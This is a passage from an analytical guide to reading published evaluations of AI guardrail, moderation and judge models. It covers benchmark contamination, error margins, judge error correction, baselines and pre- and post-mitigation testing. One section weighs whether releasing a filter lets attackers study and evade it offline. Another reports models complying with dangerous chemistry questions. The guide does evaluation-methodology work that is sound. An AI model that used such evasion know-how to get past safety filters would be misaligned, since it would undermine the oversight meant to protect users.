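Direct evidence of contamination usually has to come from the developer, who has the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, describe a Polish guardrail model they built at the company Billennium. They had planned to test it on public benchmarks, including PL-Guard, until they searched their training data for the test items and found 899 of PL-Guard's 900. They had added the test set to their training data as an ordinary source and didn't notice until this search.

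On PL-Guard, the model separated harmful from harmless text with an F1 of 0.997. Górski and colleagues attributed this to memorisation and excluded the result. On the two public benchmarks that had no overlap with the training data, F1 was 0.562 and 0.644. The benchmarks test different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of contamination exactly. Still, a team that hadn't checked for overlap could have published the 0.997 in good faith.

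A company can report such an audit without releasing either dataset. For example, *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports finding no sequence of ten or more words shared between its training data and two public benchmarks. This is good evidence against exact copies, but such a search can miss paraphrases.

Keeping a test private doesn't rule out contamination either. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds, of which a private test set prevents only direct contamination, where the test items themselves enter the training data. The other four are:

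- Derivative: the model trained on the material from which the authors made the items. A private test based on public forum posts could have this problem.
- Temporal: the model trained on information that appeared after the event in question and gives away the answer. This matters mainly for tests of prediction.
- Distributional: the items are new, but the model trained on so many similar ones that it can recognise the pattern.
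- Acquired: the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

The last kind of contamination is unlikely for a guardrail model without web access or other tools. Distributional contamination is a more realistic concern, especially if the same staff write a company's training and test examples.

Angulo and colleagues had two people code 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully reported how they dealt with direct contamination, and none covered all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed on details, so these rates are approximate. The team proposes that authors report a status for each kind, with "unknown" as a valid answer if they explain whether they couldn't verify it, didn't check or can't disclose it. Even a company with a completely private test set could do this, and readers would learn whether anyone had checked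 for contamination.

### How precise a score is

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 95% accuracy on 200 items, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 3 percentage points either way, so the tool's accuracy on similar material could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%. A competitor that scored 93% on its own 200 items might be just as good. Narrowing the margin to one point would take more than 1,800 items.

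For recall, n is the number of harmful items. Suppose only 20 of the 200 items are harmful and the tool catches 18. Its recall is 90%, but the formula is unreliable for so few items. A better method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of about 70% to 97%. A paper should therefore state the number of harmful items as well as the total, and the number in each category if it reports results by category. A set of 5,000 items may contain only a handful about self-harm.

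These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for wrong labels, or for test items that are unlike the inputs the tool will receive in use.

### Precision at the rate of harm in real traffic

Companies often make the harmful share of a test set much higher than in real traffic, so that they have enough harmful items to measure recall. This raises precision, as in the earlier example of a million prompts. If a paper gives recall and the false-positive rate, readers can correct for it by working out the precision for any harmful share h:

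precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

Suppose a filter has 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate. If half of 10,000 prompts are harmful, it flags 4,500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, so its precision is about 96%. If only 1% are harmful, it flags 90 harmful prompts and 396 harmless ones, so its precision is about 19%.

Two tests of Polish guardrail models also differed on which of two models did better. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, ran several models on 3,000 random prompts from real users. Their own smaller model had a precision of 77.65%, against 11.36% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. Górski and colleagues later ran the same two models on a public benchmark in which 43.7% of the items were harmful, and Qwen3Guard did much better, with an F1 of 0.766 against 0.475. They consider both results correct for the data each team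 used. The policies and labels differed too, so the share of harmful items doesn't fully explain the reversal.

The formula also assumes that the false-positive rate will be the same in use as in the test, but the rate can vary widely with the kind of text. With the same thresholds, Górski and colleagues' model wrongly flagged 5.5% of the harmless texts in one set and 85.5% in another, which came from a social media site and was full of profanity that moderators had allowed. Readers therefore need to know what the harmless items were like as well as how many there were. Often they can't do the calculation because the false-positive rate is missing. In *Gate AI*'s collection of published results for competing tools, it was the metric reported least often.

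### Partial substitutes for releasing the data

A company that can't publish its test set can still publish something that supports part of its claim:

| Substitute | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of items with their labels | Whether the examples are realistic and the labels sensible | Whether the score is correct |
| A data description | How large the error margins are, and how closely the test resembles the reader's own use | Whether the labels are correct |
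| Agreement figures | Whether the raters applied the policy consistently | Whether the policy is a good one |
| A public test beside the private one | Whether outsiders get a similar result with the same tool | Whether the private score is correct |
| A synthetic equivalent | How the tool behaves on similar material | Whether the real items are equally difficult |

Authors should draw the sample at random, since they may otherwise choose the clearest cases without meaning to. A reader who disputes five labels in a random sample of 50 would probably dispute about 10% of the labels in the full set, give or take 8 percentage points. The company can't use those 50 items in future secret tests, but that matters little if it has thousands.

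Wróbel and colleagues keep their 3,000 test prompts private but describe them well enough for readers to judge some of the results. They explain that they sampled the prompts at random, that two people labelled each flagged prompt and that a third settled disagreements. Their percentages imply that their smaller model flagged 85 prompts, of which 66 were harmful. Readers can work out from this that the precision of 77.65% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The researchers also disclose that nobody labelled the prompts that every model let through, which is why they give no figure for recall.

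An agreement percentage on its own is less informative than it seems, as the examples with Cohen's kappa showed. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports 96.11% for ToxicChat, from a pilot set of 720 items. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the items were toxic. Wróbel and colleagues chose not to report agreement for their training data because they don't think every text has a single correct label. A company that takes this view could publish how the raters' votes were split, so readers could see how many items were controversial.

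A public test is most informative when the company runs it with the same model, prompt and threshold as its private test and publishes all the settings. OpenAI's public results would be much easier to check if it had published the policies and the handwritten prompt.

Synthetic data can look realistic. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews in the style of Anthropic's and asked 30 people to tell real ones from synthetic ones. The participants were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing. But a synthetic prompt that looks real can still be easier to classify than a real one, so a company that offers a synthetic set should report its tool's scores on both the synthetic set and the real one. It should also check that the synthetic set is anonymous. Wen and Li based their interviews on public information about real people, and the best AI systems in their test could name the person behind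 almost half of them. They designed the interviews for this purpose, but a company that generates synthetic messages from customer records could create the same risk by accident.

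## Judging a tool whose code, prompts or model are not released

Public test data are not enough to check a score if the tool that produced it is private. Most safety tools have several parts, and a company may release some and withhold others, so readers should check whether each part is public.

### The parts of a safety tool

| Part | What it does | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
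| Test generator | Writes or selects the inputs | Produce the same test, or see which kinds of attack it favours |
| Tested system | Replies to the inputs, using a model, its instructions and any filters around it | Get the same replies |
| Policy text | Defines what counts as harmful | Tell what the harm rate measures, or relabel any reply |
| Judge model and its prompt | Decides whether each reply broke the policy | Get the same verdicts, or measure how often they are wrong |
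| Threshold | Turns a score into a verdict | Get the same recall and false-positive rate, even with the same model |
| Scoring script | Turns the verdicts into the published figures | See how the authors counted refusals, failed runs and repeated attempts |

An automated tester such as SAGE has most of these parts. A guardrail model is itself the judge, and its developers usually compare its verdicts with human labels.

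Outsiders can sometimes build a substitute for a missing part. With a good description, they could write a new test generator, and a similar harm rate would support the original claim. Replacing a judge is riskier, because a different score could mean either that the original claim is false or that the new judge is worse. PolicyGuard, for example, uses a language model to check each action an AI agent is about to take, and according to *NOMOS* (2026), its developers reported worse results when they replaced that model.

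### Code, weights and hosted models

Released code shows how a tool works, but the code may depend on a model that isn't included. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the same model on new inputs for as long as they like, though the weights don't show which examples the model learned from.

A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and users send text to it through an interface. Outsiders can test it, but the company can replace the model, change its instructions or withdraw it without telling them. If a score changes, outsiders can't rerun the old version to find out why.

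A tool that relies on an unreleased model is easier to judge if its documentation gives the model's exact name. IBM's documentation for one of its safety tools, *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, has some examples that call "gpt-4o" and one that calls "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The undated name may refer to different versions over time, so only the dated one identifies a single version. A dated name is useful only while the provider still offers that version.

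Developers update released models too, but users can see the changes and keep the old files. The public page for IBM's *granite-guardian-3.1-8b* lists 12 changes, including a typo correction in the function get_probabilities. A user who had copied the earlier code could learn of the error from this list.

Some models are available both as a hosted service and as a download. NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* is a hosted preview of a model whose weights IBM has released, so outsiders can check whether the two versions give the same answers.

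### Granite Guardian's training data and labels

IBM's Granite Guardian is a family of guardrail models, and Young's test in the previous section included some later versions. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025), a paper in NAACL's 2025 industry track, presented the first two models, which have about 2 billion (2B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters. A footnote directs readers to a longer technical report, also called *Granite Guardian* (2024). Readers need the longer version because the conference paper refers to an appendix for its risk definitions, but its nine pages don't include one.

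Granite Guardian receives a message and the definition of a risk, and answers "Yes" or "No". To calculate a probability, the software takes the model's 20 most likely first words, adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes", and divides by the total for "yes" and "no" together. Users can choose the threshold for this probability. The models check for harm in general, six narrower risks such as violence and profanity, and three problems in systems that answer from retrieved documents, such as claims that the documents don't support.

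Padhi and colleagues took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had three language models reply to them, producing 7,000 prompt-response pairs for training. They later added 1,000 pairs that were hard for early versions of Granite Guardian to classify, and about 2,000 synthetic pairs. Three people labelled each pair. The training data also included other synthetic examples, and the report includes the main prompts used to generate them. Neither document gives the total size of the training set.

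The labellers worked for DataForce, an annotation company. The report gives the gender, education, ethnicity and state of 18 of them and includes their instructions. IBM calls the group socioeconomically diverse, but all 18 were in the United States, so readers elsewhere may want to check whether the labels fit local ideas of what is offensive.

Agreement between the labellers ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across categories. The report doesn't say whether these figures are Cohen's kappas or simple percentages. Most of them are very good if they are kappas, but they are much weaker evidence if they are percentages.

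In the conference paper, but not the longer report, Padhi and colleagues describe two ways they combined the three labels. Under the strict rule, a prompt was unsafe if at least two people had marked it unsafe, and under the relaxed rule, one was enough. They don't say which rule they used to train the released models. A model trained under the relaxed rule would probably flag more prompts.

### Granite Guardian's scores

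According to its model card, IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* has public weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

The longer report also gives the main test settings, none of which appear in the conference paper. Padhi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, ran each item once, and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They counted a ToxicChat message as harmful if either of the dataset's two labels applied. OpenAI did not explain this choice in its own ToxicChat test.

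The table shows the results on all the harm benchmarks together. AUC is the chance that a random harmful item gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| F1 | 0.674 | 0.758 |
| Precision | 61.4% | 78.1% |
| Recall | 74.7% | 73.5% |
| Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | 50.4% | 67.6% |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 18.5% | 29.0% |
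| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 2.1% | 7.2% |

In the first four rows, AUC uses no threshold and the other metrics use a threshold of 0.5. Padhi and colleagues don't give the overall false-positive rate at 0.5, but they give the number of harmful and harmless items in each dataset. From these, a reader can work out that the rate was about 14% for the 8B model and 32% for the 2B model. The 2B model had slightly higher recall but more than twice as many false positives.

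The last three rows matter most to a company that expects few harmful messages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. With a 10% false-positive rate, the 8B model would catch about 68 of them and wrongly flag 990 harmless messages. With a 1% rate, it would wrongly flag only 99 but catch just 29 harmful ones. The conference paper reports only F1 and AUC for the harm benchmarks, and neither shows this trade-off.

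Outsiders can repeat most of these tests because the weights and benchmarks are public. They may not get exactly the same figures, because Padhi and colleagues used only a sample of one benchmark, SafeRLHF, and did not say which items they sampled.

### What remains unpublished

Neither document links to the training set or to the individual labels. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* contrasts its Granite models, whose data sources and methods IBM discloses, with "open" models that come with only their weights. That is a fair description of Granite Guardian, but readers who know where the training examples came from still don't have the examples themselves.

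For example, readers may want to know whether Granite Guardian saw any test prompts in training. All the prompts in one benchmark, AegisSafetyTest, and some in another, BeaverTails, come from the same Anthropic dataset as its training prompts. The 8B model got its best F1, 0.874, on AegisSafetyTest. This could easily be a coincidence, and a shared source doesn't mean that any prompt appears in both sets. Padhi and colleagues describe the benchmarks as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but they don't report a search for shared prompts, which anyone with the training set could do quickly.

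In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) released their guardrail models, the code and the training data, which has about 127,000 examples. Outsiders can search that data for test prompts and, if they find any, retrain the model without them to see if its scores fall.

### IBM's policy-adherence tool

An AI agent can take actions, such as cancelling a customer's flight, and company rules say when it may do so. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe a tool from IBM for enforcing such rules, which they presented in EMNLP's 2025 industry track. It works in three steps:

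1. A language model reads the company's policy document and works out which rules apply to which action. A human expert can review the result.
2. A language model writes Python code to check those rules, tests the code, and revises it until it passes or runs out of attempts.
3. When the agent is about to act, the code checks the action. If the action would break a rule, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

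Zwerdling and colleagues tested the tool on τ-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. They used the 22 airline tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids, and ran each task ten times. The agent's success rate was 45.0% without the tool and 68.5% with it. The share of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded rose from 22.7% (5 tasks) to 50% (11 tasks). The researchers call these results preliminary, and 22 tasks from one airline policy are a small test.

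The first pair of figures shows why a scoring script is useful. The paper defines its measure as the chance that "at least k" of the ten attempts succeed. With k equal to 1, this would be the share of tasks with at least one success, but no whole number of the 22 tasks gives 45.0%. Ninety-nine successes in 220 attempts would give exactly that, so the figure is presumably the average success rate. A reader with the script could confirm this.

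The paper states that the code and data are available and gives the address of a public repository. It prints only examples of the prompts, so readers need the repository for the rest. The team did not train a guardrail model, so it had no weights to release.

| Part | Granite Guardian | Policy-adherence tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Public weights | General-purpose models, several of them hosted |
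| Model version | Exact | No dates for the hosted models |
| Code | Public examples of use; no mention of training or scoring scripts | Public, according to the paper |
| Training data | Described | Not applicable |
| Test data | Public benchmarks | Public benchmark, plus 61 tests written by the team |
| Prompts | Mostly printed in the longer report | Examples in the paper |
| Threshold | 0.5 | Not applicable |

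The missing dates could matter because the choice of model made a big difference. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests for the generated code. Code written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of them on average, but code written by GPT-4o passed only 31%. Two versions of the same model would probably differ much less, but readers can't be sure.

Even with the right version, the same policy may produce different code each time. IBM warns in its documentation that the language model's output varies and that a person should review it. To reproduce the τ-bench result, an outsider would therefore need the code the model wrote for that experiment. It is worth checking whether the repository includes it.

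Readers can also check whether the links work. An early page for IBM's software package listed github.ibm.com, a company address, as the source of the code, instead of the public repository named in the paper. The package is now easy to install, and Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes how to use it in Langflow, a program for building AI agents. Other developers can now find faults in the tool by using it, even if they never try to reproduce the paper.

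### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a judge model labels replies as harmful or harmless, its mistakes affect the published harm rate. Readers can correct for them if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged, or 100% minus the false-positive rate.

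The observed harm rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for judge models. They trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, since otherwise the judge does no better than chance.

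Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity flags 5% of 10,000 replies, or 500. The true harm rate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True harm rate | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.5% | 404 | 96 |
| 97% | 2.3% | 207 | 293 |
| 95% | 0% | 0 | 500 |

A judge with 95% specificity wrongly flags about 5% of harmless replies as harmful. If a paper reports a 5% harm rate but not the judge's specificity, readers can't tell whether the system produced any harmful replies.

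Sensitivity matters less in this example. With specificity at 97%, the true rate would be 2.6% if sensitivity were 80%, and 2.1% if it were 100%. But a judge that misses many harmful replies can make the observed rate too low. If it never raised a false alarm but caught only half of the harmful replies, an observed rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%.

A harm rate that isn't corrected for the judge's errors can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, the measured rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 23%. A company with a fairly safe product might therefore benefit from publishing its judge's error rates.

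Reporting a judge's precision doesn't replace reporting its specificity. SAGE, for example, reports its judge's precision and recall, but readers can't work out the specificity without knowing what share of the expert-labelled sample was positive.

#### How many human labels the correction needs

To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, authors need replies with both a human label and the judge's verdict, which Lee and colleagues call a calibration set. A small set may leave the true harm rate uncertain. If a judge correctly passed 194 of 200 harmless replies, its estimated specificity would be 97%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 93.6% to 98.6%. With an observed harm rate of 5% and sensitivity of 90%, the true rate could then be anywhere from 0% to about 4.1%. Reducing the margin of error on the true rate to one percentage point either way would take roughly 1,400 harmless replies.

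When harm is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so authors should label more harmless replies than harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few of each kind first, perhaps ten, and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. The calibration set doesn't need the same share of harmful replies as the test set, but the judge has to be equally accurate on both. For example, error rates measured for a violence policy may not apply to a misinformation policy.

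A judge's measured error rates may not apply to every tested system. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity flags 5% of one system's replies and 4% of another's. If its specificity is 96% for the first system and 97% for the second, the true harm rate is just under 1.2% for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a small remaining bias can put the wrong system ahead in a close comparison. It asks authors to say whether they used one calibration set for all the systems and to justify that choice. It also asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and whether the published scores are corrected, all of which authors can report without releasing the judge.

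### Whether releasing a filter helps people evade it

Companies have a reasonable security argument for keeping a filter private. Someone with a copy can study it and test it as often as they like, without the company seeing the attempts or blocking their account. If the company uses the same filter in its products, any attack that works on the copy may work there too. Padhi and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks could make Granite Guardian give unsafe outputs.

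IBM released it anyway and has since released several newer versions. OpenAI and Alibaba have also published the weights of guardrail models, as has Meta for several generations of Llama Guard. Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, which enforces rules on AI agents, as open-source software. These companies evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk. Outsiders have used the released models to find problems, as Young did by testing them on previously unseen prompts.

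This experience doesn't prove that release is harmless. None of the companies' publications discussed here measures whether evasion became more common after release, and a company might not notice evasion of a model that other people run. Companies also don't have to release the filter they rely on. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard but not Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it is based on. That limits the security risk, but tests of the public model don't show how well the private one works.

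Keeping a filter secret also has limits. People can learn something about it by using the product and seeing what it blocks. If a filter works only as long as nobody understands it, a leak or enough testing could defeat it.

The security argument for secrecy is much stronger for some parts of a tool than for others. The weights and threshold of a live filter could be useful to an attacker. Rules like those in IBM's policy-adherence tool are often less sensitive, because a customer who knows that an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking still can't change the booking time in its database. A judge model that scores only offline tests doesn't protect a product, so releasing its prompt doesn't directly expose one, although the prompt may contain policy details that the company wants to keep private. An attacker probably couldn't use a scoring script or a judge's error rates,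 so a company that keeps its filter secret for security reasons can still publish both.

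## Reading improvements over an unnamed or weak baseline

A claim of improvement depends on both the tool's score and the baseline's. If a company reports that its new filter catches 20% more attacks than "our production system", the old system could be a strong classifier or a list of banned words that nobody has updated in years, so readers can't tell whether the new filter is good or the old one was poor.

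A company may have security reasons for not naming the system it relies on. It can still disclose the system's type, age, training data and absolute score on the same test. The score is the most useful of these, because it lets a reader judge the new filter without knowing what the old one was.

### What a 30% reduction can mean

Suppose a company reports that a new safeguard cut harmful replies by 30%, based on 10,000 replies from the old system and another 10,000 from the new one. Either of these results would fit:

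| Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Difference | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 300 fewer | 23% to 36% reduction |
| 10 | 7 | 3 fewer | 73% reduction to 84% increase |

The intervals come from a standard approximation for the ratio of two counts, a before and b after, from samples of equal size:

ln(b/a) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)

The second result could easily be due to chance. If the safeguard did nothing, each of the 17 harmful replies would be equally likely to turn up in either sample, like 17 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 would happen about 63% of the time. Running both systems on the same prompts helps, but not enough here. Even if the new system fixed three harmful replies and introduced none, a result that one-sided would occur by chance 25% of the time. With separate samples, a 30% reduction becomes statistically significant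 at about 73 harmful replies before and 51 after.

A percent sign can also mean either a relative change or a difference in percentage points. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, describe a TikTok system in which a model that needs little compute picks out suspicious videos and a large multimodal model, which reads images as well as text, examines them. They report that the large model improved F1 by 66.50% over a traditional classifier and beat untuned models by 45.55% on PR-AUC, a summary of precision and recall across all thresholds. The first figure is a relative change, from 36.81 to 61.29. The second is a difference in percentage points, from 23.17 to 68.73, which is a relative increase of about 197%. Readers can tell that the second improvement is the larger one in relative terms because the paper prints the absolute scores. It also names the classifier (X-VLM)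 and says that the test set had 50,000 items.

### Weak prompts and untuned models

General-purpose models are popular baselines because anyone can name and run them, but their scores depend on how each paper uses them. In *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of tools that supervise language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified harmful prompts 10.0 points more accurately with a longer prompt than with a minimal one. But the minimal prompt was best for two of the four models tested. *BELLS-O* used it for every general-purpose model and acknowledges that this understates what Claude can do.

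A baseline model can score poorly because it was not given the relevant rules. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation task with 94 categories at its most detailed level. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 82.1% when the model received relevant rules along with each item. A company that compares its specialised tool with a general model that has never seen the policy is therefore largely measuring the benefit of seeing the policy.

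Baselines can be too strong as well. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from reasoning in writing before they answer. On a mathematics benchmark, one commercial model gained only 2.7 points over a baseline that asked only for the answer, because the model often wrote out its reasoning anyway. When the researchers cut off the baseline answers after a few words, the gain was 16.0 points. Both measurements are correct, but readers need a description of the baseline to interpret either one.

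Weak baselines are a familiar problem outside safety research. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on training language models to reason and found that most reported scores for the original models that were well below the official ones. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers on solving equations with machine learning, 60 of which understated the performance of conventional methods. To prevent this, *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026) recommends giving the baseline the same tuning budget as the new method and marking any scores copied from elsewhere.

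### TikTok's short-video governance paper

*Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from EMNLP's industry track, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. It describes a way for TikTok to prepare multimodal models to moderate short videos. The researchers gave two public models, LLaVA-OV and Qwen2.5-VL, extra training on video descriptions, questions based on the moderation guidelines, and step-by-step reasoning. The training covered sexually suggestive content, unoriginal content and fake engagement. They kept a fourth issue, shocking graphic content, for testing only.

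The team tested the models in two ways. In the zero-shot test, the model classified videos without further training. In the other, the team first fine-tuned it as a classifier on human-labelled videos. The table gives accuracy for the version that learned all three training tasks together, using the base model that the team chose for each issue in the fine-tuned test:

| Issue (base model) | Zero-shot, before and after | Gain in points | Fine-tuned, before and after | Gain in points |
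|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive (LLaVA-OV) | 70.68% → 82.13% | 11.45 | 84.05% → 85.52% | 1.47 |
| Unoriginal (Qwen2.5-VL) | 51.69% → 75.40% | 23.71 | 71.53% → 75.79% | 4.26 |
| Fake engagement (LLaVA-OV) | 48.66% → 75.81% | 27.15 | 84.35% → 84.46% | 0.11 |
| Shocking graphic (LLaVA-OV) | 71.19% → 75.13% | 3.94 | 89.86% → 94.93% | 5.07 |

For fake engagement, the extra training produced a 27-point gain over an untuned model but almost none over a fine-tuned one. Wang, Sun and colleagues say the platform uses the fine-tuned version, so the second comparison is more relevant to it. They acknowledge that gains over fine-tuned models are generally smaller.

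The zero-shot baselines for unoriginal content and fake engagement were close to guessing. Half of the roughly 1,000 test videos for each issue were violations, so random guessing would score 50% accuracy. LLaVA-OV's accuracy and F1 on fake engagement (48.66% and 65.20%) imply that the untuned model flagged about 96% of the violations and 99% of the acceptable videos. Because it flagged nearly everything, almost any training that taught it to label some videos acceptable would have produced a large gain.

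Accuracy on shocking content rose 5 points, but AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose only from 99.18% to 99.26%. The original model already ranked these videos almost perfectly, so a better threshold might have closed most of the accuracy gap without any extra training.

The answer format may have affected the Qwen results. The team scored each answer by its first word, and found that Qwen sometimes answered "Yes" and then correctly explained why the video broke no rule. They say this scoring method understates the model's reasoning ability, but don't measure by how much, or whether it affected the baseline more than the trained version.

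The results should also have included a small classifier trained for one issue, since the team explains that platforms usually deploy these and presents the new method as a replacement for them. GPT-4o, which was tested without fine-tuning, scored 75.71%, 65.97%, 64.15% and 74.62% on the four issues. The team concludes that GPT-4o struggles to understand complex guidelines, but readers can check the sample prompt in the paper to see how much of the guidelines it contains.

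The preprint doesn't report a live experiment or announce a release of data, code or weights. But it names every baseline, gives absolute scores for each issue, states the size and balance of the test sets, and includes the fine-tuned comparison where the method looks least impressive. The criticisms above all rely on figures the team chose to publish.

### RAVEN++ and live experiments

RAVEN++, the video-advertisement model by Ji, Yang and colleagues in the same industry track, was tested on public data, proprietary data and a live service, so readers need to identify three baselines. For the public data, a name and version may be enough. For the proprietary data, the paper has to give the baseline's absolute score and training data. For the live service, readers need to know what checked the advertisements before, how many advertisements each system handled and for how long. A large gain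 over a weak model on public data wouldn't show that RAVEN++ beats a well-maintained production system.

Live experiments are valuable because they use real traffic, but companies often report them in less detail than offline tests. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested their system on 12 types of violation and found an average increase of 41.27% in "action volume", the amount of automatic moderation. They list the increase for each type, from 22.03% to 65.62%, but not the starting values, sample size or duration. The average gives every type equal weight, so the increase in total volume could be anywhere in that range. They also report that precision improved by 19.16%, which could mean a relative change or percentage points. If precision started at 60%, it would rise to about 71% in the first case and 79% in the second.

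*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, a moderation system at the video platform Kuaishou. In live tests on two of the company's services, the rate at which users reported videos fell by 24.34% and 18.98%. The main text doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users in the test or its duration. Each service shows more than 16 million videos a day, so chance is a less likely explanation than in the example of 10 and 7, but the length of the test still matters. If users reported one view in 10,000 and each group had 1% of the traffic, the control group would produce 16 reports a day. A 24% fall would then take about a week to become statistically significant, and longer if reports came in clusters.

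KuaiMod's offline results are much easier to judge because Lu and colleagues released a benchmark of 1,000 videos, named their baselines and gave absolute scores. KuaiMod's accuracy was 92.4%, against 52.7% for the same base model without training and 82.3% for a competing model fine-tuned on the same videos. Since 578 of the 1,000 videos were acceptable, a program that approved everything would have scored 57.8%, more than the untrained model. The 10-point lead over the fine-tuned competitor is therefore better evidence than the 40-point gain over the untrained model.

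Platforms can publish live experiments in full. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials of 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the first, the filter reduced views of reported offensive comments by 12%. The paper also gives the dates, the 30-day periods before and after users joined the trial, and the averages with their spread. After joining, the control group averaged 2.354 such views per user and the filtered group 2.070. The filter therefore prevented about 0.28 views per user, which readers could not work out from the 12% figure alone.

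### Scores before and after a safeguard

A safeguard's effect is the difference between the scores with and without it, so readers can't judge the effect from one score. Suppose a chatbot with a new filter answers 2% of harmful requests. If it answered 40% without the filter, the filter stopped 95% of the harmful answers. If it answered only 2.5% without the filter, the filter stopped 20% of them. The chatbot is equally safe in this test either way, but there is good evidence that the filter works only in the first case.

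Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, make a similar argument about whole AI models. Their paper, published in March 2025 by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing. Testing it shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards. Testing the post-mitigation model, with its safety training and filters, shows how well it refuses dangerous requests. The two results together have different implications from either one alone:

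| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capabilities found | Probably safe to deploy, even with public weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable version |
| Dangerous capabilities found | May be safe as a hosted service if the company protects the weights and safeguards | Not ready for deployment |

The researchers found that companies rarely reported results for a model both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported specific scores for both versions of o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often these refused, and gave no scores for the models with safeguards. Google's evaluations of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Meta published a single sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks from Llama 3.1, and didn't make clear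 which version it described. The report on DeepSeek-V3 had no safety evaluation at all. These models are now old, so the findings aren't evidence of what the companies publish today.

Bowen and colleagues also tested four models on 39 dangerous chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and the other three models with 10–15%. On a separate multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge, GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75%, so two models with similar knowledge had very different safeguards. The researchers had no access to pre-mitigation versions of the models, so they measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which models almost never refuse. They present the results as an illustration, which seems appropriate because the set of dangerous questions was so small.

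One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate may not matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still shows whether the safeguards would work on a more capable successor. Another objection is that a model that refuses nothing is itself a security risk, and a company may have to create one specially for the test. They think strict access controls can manage that risk. Both problems are less serious for a separate filter, which a company can switch off in an offline test.

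### Reporting results when absolute rates are confidential

A company may be reluctant to publish an absolute rate of harmful content because it reveals how much harm occurs on its platform. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) at Pinterest measure the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. They withhold the absolute figures for sensitive policies, citing "regulatory and legal obligations" that they don't specify.

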